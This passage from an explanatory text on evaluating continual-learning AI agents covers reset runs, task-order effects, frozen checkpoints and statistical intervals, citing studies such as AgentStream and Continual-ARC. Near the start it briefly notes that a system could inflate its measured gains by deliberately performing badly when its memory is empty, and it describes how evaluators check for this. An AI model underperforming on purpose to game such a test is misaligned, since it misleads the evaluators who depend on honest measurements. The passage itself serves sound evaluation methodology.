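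Their starting points also differed. Qwen trained inside an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools, files and notes. Before training, it solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness, against 31 without it, so part of what it learned was how to use the harness. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too. Reset runs have a weakness, because a system can raise its score by performing badly whenever its memory is empty. Lenton and colleagues therefore also run the bare model when they verify outside submissions, and flag any system whose reset run does worse. They use 50 private rules for this check, which also prevents developers from tuning on the test.

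Dividing by the reset run's budget use creates a further problem, which also affects ratios of losses. A learner that cuts use from 2% to 1% of the budget saves half, while one that cuts it from 100% to 90% saves a tenth, even though its absolute saving is ten times as large. For this reason, Lenton and colleagues report absolute use beside the shares and give no single overall score. They also record computation but leave it out of the score, because nobody knows how many prompt tokens a weight update is worth, and any fixed exchange rate would decide the comparison in advance.

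### Order

Even with the same learner, items and budget, the order of arrival can change the result. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including coding, web research and customer support, and presented them in three ways. In the isolated condition, the agent starts each benchmark with no experience. In the sequential condition, it works through the benchmarks one after another and keeps its experience. In the interleaved condition, tasks from all six arrive mixed together. The agents receive no correct answers and learn only from their own judgement of how each attempt went.

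Two of the five learning methods, ACE and A-Mem, behaved very differently with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ACE keeps a growing list of advice that the model reads before every task. A-Mem stores notes and retrieves only those that seem relevant. Without learning, the model scored 45.8%.

| | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 47.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% |
| A-Mem | 47.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

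A-Mem's lead over ACE grows from 0.6 points to 8 when tasks are interleaved. Yan and colleagues explain this by interference. ACE keeps advice from one kind of task in its prompt while working on every other kind, whereas retrieval filters most of that advice out. Across all three models, ACE's average gain over no learning fell from 2.3 points when tasks were isolated to −1.3 when they were interleaved, while each of the three methods that retrieve notes had its largest gain when tasks were interleaved. The ranking also depended on the model, since A-Mem was the best of the five methods with GPT-5.4 and the worst with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

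The spread across seeds weakens the numbers for individual methods. Each figure averages three runs that shuffle the tasks differently, and one benchmark, a set of telecom support conversations named Tau2, varied enormously. In the isolated condition, A-Mem averaged 50.0% on Tau2 with a standard deviation of 36.2 points. This alone gives its isolated score over six benchmarks a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than the 2.7 points by which A-Mem improved between isolated and interleaved. Leaving Tau2 out of the averages gives a different picture:

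| Five benchmarks, without Tau2 | No learning | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9% | 43.8% | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| A-Mem | 44.9% | 47.2% | 45.5% | 45.3% |

A-Mem still leads in every order, but mixing the tasks no longer helps it. ACE now falls below the model without learning in all three orders. Interleaving still hurts ACE, so the evidence for interference in ACE is stronger than the evidence that variety helps A-Mem.

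AppWorld comes first in the sequence, so the agent starts it with no experience, and its 50 tasks appear in the same order as in the isolated condition. The two conditions are therefore identical on AppWorld, yet their three-seed averages differ by 1.4 points on average over the 15 combinations of model and method, and by up to 2.4 points. This is noise, so a difference of that size on any one benchmark is not evidence of an effect of order.

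Order mattered less in *Continual-ARC*. Lenton and colleagues reran GLM-5.3 Flash on streams ranging from one rule at a time to fully shuffled. In every ordering, the two methods that stored programs saved the most on familiar rules, followed by the cache of examples and then the harness with its standard instructions. Each *Continual-ARC* puzzle has a label that identifies its rule, so a method can look up the right memory regardless of which puzzles came in between, whereas the agents in *AgentStream* had to work out which experience applied.

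### Frozen checkpoints and paired runs

The past-data test also works for agents that learn in use. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze copies of agents based on Gemini 3.6 Flash after every 50 tasks. They tested each copy on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds still to come, with eight attempts per task. On one stream, the early tasks required the agent to ask the user for missing details, while the later ones supplied every detail and penalised needless questions. The figures are percentage points relative to the agent's score before the stream, and the loss column includes drops in score on a kind of task both before and after the agent trained on it.

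| Method | Gain at the end | Average gain over checkpoints | Gain right after training on each kind | Loss from training on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, which retrieves stored lessons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| GEPA, which rewrites part of the prompt | 4.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Meta-Harness, which edits prompt, files and code | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

All three methods finish with nearly the same score. GEPA had the largest gain, 15.5 points on the first kind of task, and the largest loss, 13 of those points during the second.

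The loss column somewhat overstates the decline in skill because it counts drops in score and ignores rises. An agent whose skill never changed would still show a loss whenever chance made its second score lower. If each score has a standard error of $\sigma$, the average loss recorded for such an agent is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. With 50 tasks and eight attempts, $\sigma$ is at most 2.5 points, so chance alone could produce an average loss of up to 1.4 points. Meta-Harness's loss of 0.5 is within that range, but GEPA's loss of 6.5 is far above it.

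*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent that learns from a stream of five trading episodes with a copy that follows the same stream but stores nothing. Each measure of loss is the learning agent's drop minus the copy's, which has the same bias. The paper also tests each frozen agent with its stored notes and skills switched off. This second comparison showed that the apparent success of one method, SkillOpt, was false. SkillOpt scored 0.76 above the non-learning agent on new episodes similar to those it had learned from, but switching its skills off made almost no difference to its held-out results (−0.03). SkillBoost gained 1.60, and switching its skills off lowered its results by 1.24, so its gain did depend on what the agent had stored.

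In another of their tests, a market relation changed after three episodes, and no method adapted reliably. The method that improved most after two episodes under the new relation, a memory built from single pieces of evidence, also generalised worst in the streams without a change.

An average over a whole stream can easily hide how a method performs at the moment of change. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, ran 20 models through 18 simulated applications, such as ticket booking and server administration, whose layout or rules sometimes changed without notice. Each model went through every stream twice, once keeping its notes and once with them wiped between tasks. Its score at the moment of change is its average on the first task that each change affected.

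| Model | Notes wiped | Notes kept | Notes kept, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks second of the four models overall but last right after a change. Keeping notes triples every model's score, but much of that benefit disappears for a task or more when the notes go out of date. Recovery time depends on the type of change. By the fourth affected task, the advantage from keeping notes had returned to its old level when resources had moved, but was still 8.7 points below it when a different tool had become necessary. The runs with and without notes are imperfectly paired because an agent's actions carry over to later tasks, so the two runs can end up in different situations.

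### How to form an interval

The tracking learner's 1 mistake and the frozen learner's 400 are exact counts on a recorded stream, so comparing them requires no confidence interval. The evaluator does need one to estimate what would happen if she ran the learners again or ran them on another stream. The first estimate requires repeated runs on the same stream, and the second requires runs on several streams.

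Repeated runs on the same stream measure the learner's own randomness, but three runs are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. For A-Mem on Tau2 in the isolated condition, the interval would be 50% plus or minus 90 points, which is wider than the 0–100% scale. The no-learning scores in *AgentStream* come from a single run per model, and each model's five methods are all compared with that one run, so an unluckily low score would make all five look helpful.

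A comparison needs repeated runs even when each run contains many scored decisions. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin and colleagues found that, among the five strongest models on each of the eight tasks, variation between repeated runs of the same system accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or harness. Some of the variation between runs came from habits that lasted for a whole run, such as sleeping too long or forgetting the instructions. When one such habit affects hundreds of scored decisions in a run, those decisions are closer to one observation than to hundreds.

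Rounds within a stream are dependent in the same way. Suppose two learners differ by 1 point of accuracy over 10,000 rounds, and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 from round to round. If the rounds were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0 to 2 points. Now suppose that the difference in one round has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 0.81 with the one after, and so on. The variance of an average is then larger by the factor

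$$\frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 19$$

The 10,000 rounds carry as much information as 526 independent ones, and the interval runs from −3.3 to 5.3 points. Tests that treat rounds as independent, such as McNemar's, would produce false positives.

The evaluator can build the interval without knowing the correlation. She can cut the stream into 20 blocks of 500 consecutive rounds and compute the difference between the two learners in each block. The interval is then the mean of the 20 differences plus or minus 2.09 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{20}$. The blocks have to be much longer than the dependence, which fades after about 50 rounds in this example. Taking differences within each block also removes the difficulty that the two learners share, such as a hard week.

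Blocks do not help when the result depends on a rare event. The tracking learner's lead on the thousand-round stream comes entirely from one change. Ten blocks of 100 rounds would give an interval of 3 to 77 percentage points for its advantage, but six of those blocks show no difference and the other four show the effects of that one change. An evaluator who wants to know how the learners cope with changes in general needs many changes, because her sample size is the number of changes. Huang and colleagues' scores at the moment of change are averages over 26 changes. If an affected task scored either 0 or 100, each model's average would have a standard error of about 10 points. Comparing two models change by change would reduce the error of the difference, but the order of the lower three models in the table could still be due to chance.

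Lenton and colleagues resample whole rules in *Continual-ARC* because the eight puzzles that share a rule succeed or fail together. Two learners count as different only if the interval for their rule-by-rule difference excludes zero. They point out that this method leaves out variation between learning runs. When they ran GLM-5.3 Flash three times from scratch with its standard harness, it saved 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37 on familiar rules. The first run's interval included zero, while the third's started at 0.25.

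Paired runs should also take place at the same time. Between Lenton and colleagues' first runs and their later ones, the company serving the model changed its system, and the model began to produce text faster. They repeated the reset runs in case its behaviour had changed too. GLM with expert guidance appeared to save 0.10 on new rules when compared with the old reset runs, with an interval that excluded zero, but it saved 0.01 when compared with reset runs from the same week as each test.

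When only one stream exists and an evaluator needs a significance test, Haug and colleagues recommend distributed cross-validation. The evaluator runs, say, ten copies of each learner in parallel. For each new item, one randomly chosen copy of each learner makes a prediction and the other nine train on the item. The ten scores give a measure of spread, at roughly ten times the computation. Because all ten copies go through the same changes at the same times, the spread shows how much the result depends on which items a learner trained on, but not how the learners would rank on a stream that changed differently.

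Confidence intervals must be wider when a study makes more comparisons. Among 45 comparisons with no real effects, about two would pass a 5% significance test by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and Lenton and colleagues apply it when they plot several learners together. With 45 comparisons and plenty of data for each, this makes the intervals about 1.7 times as wide.
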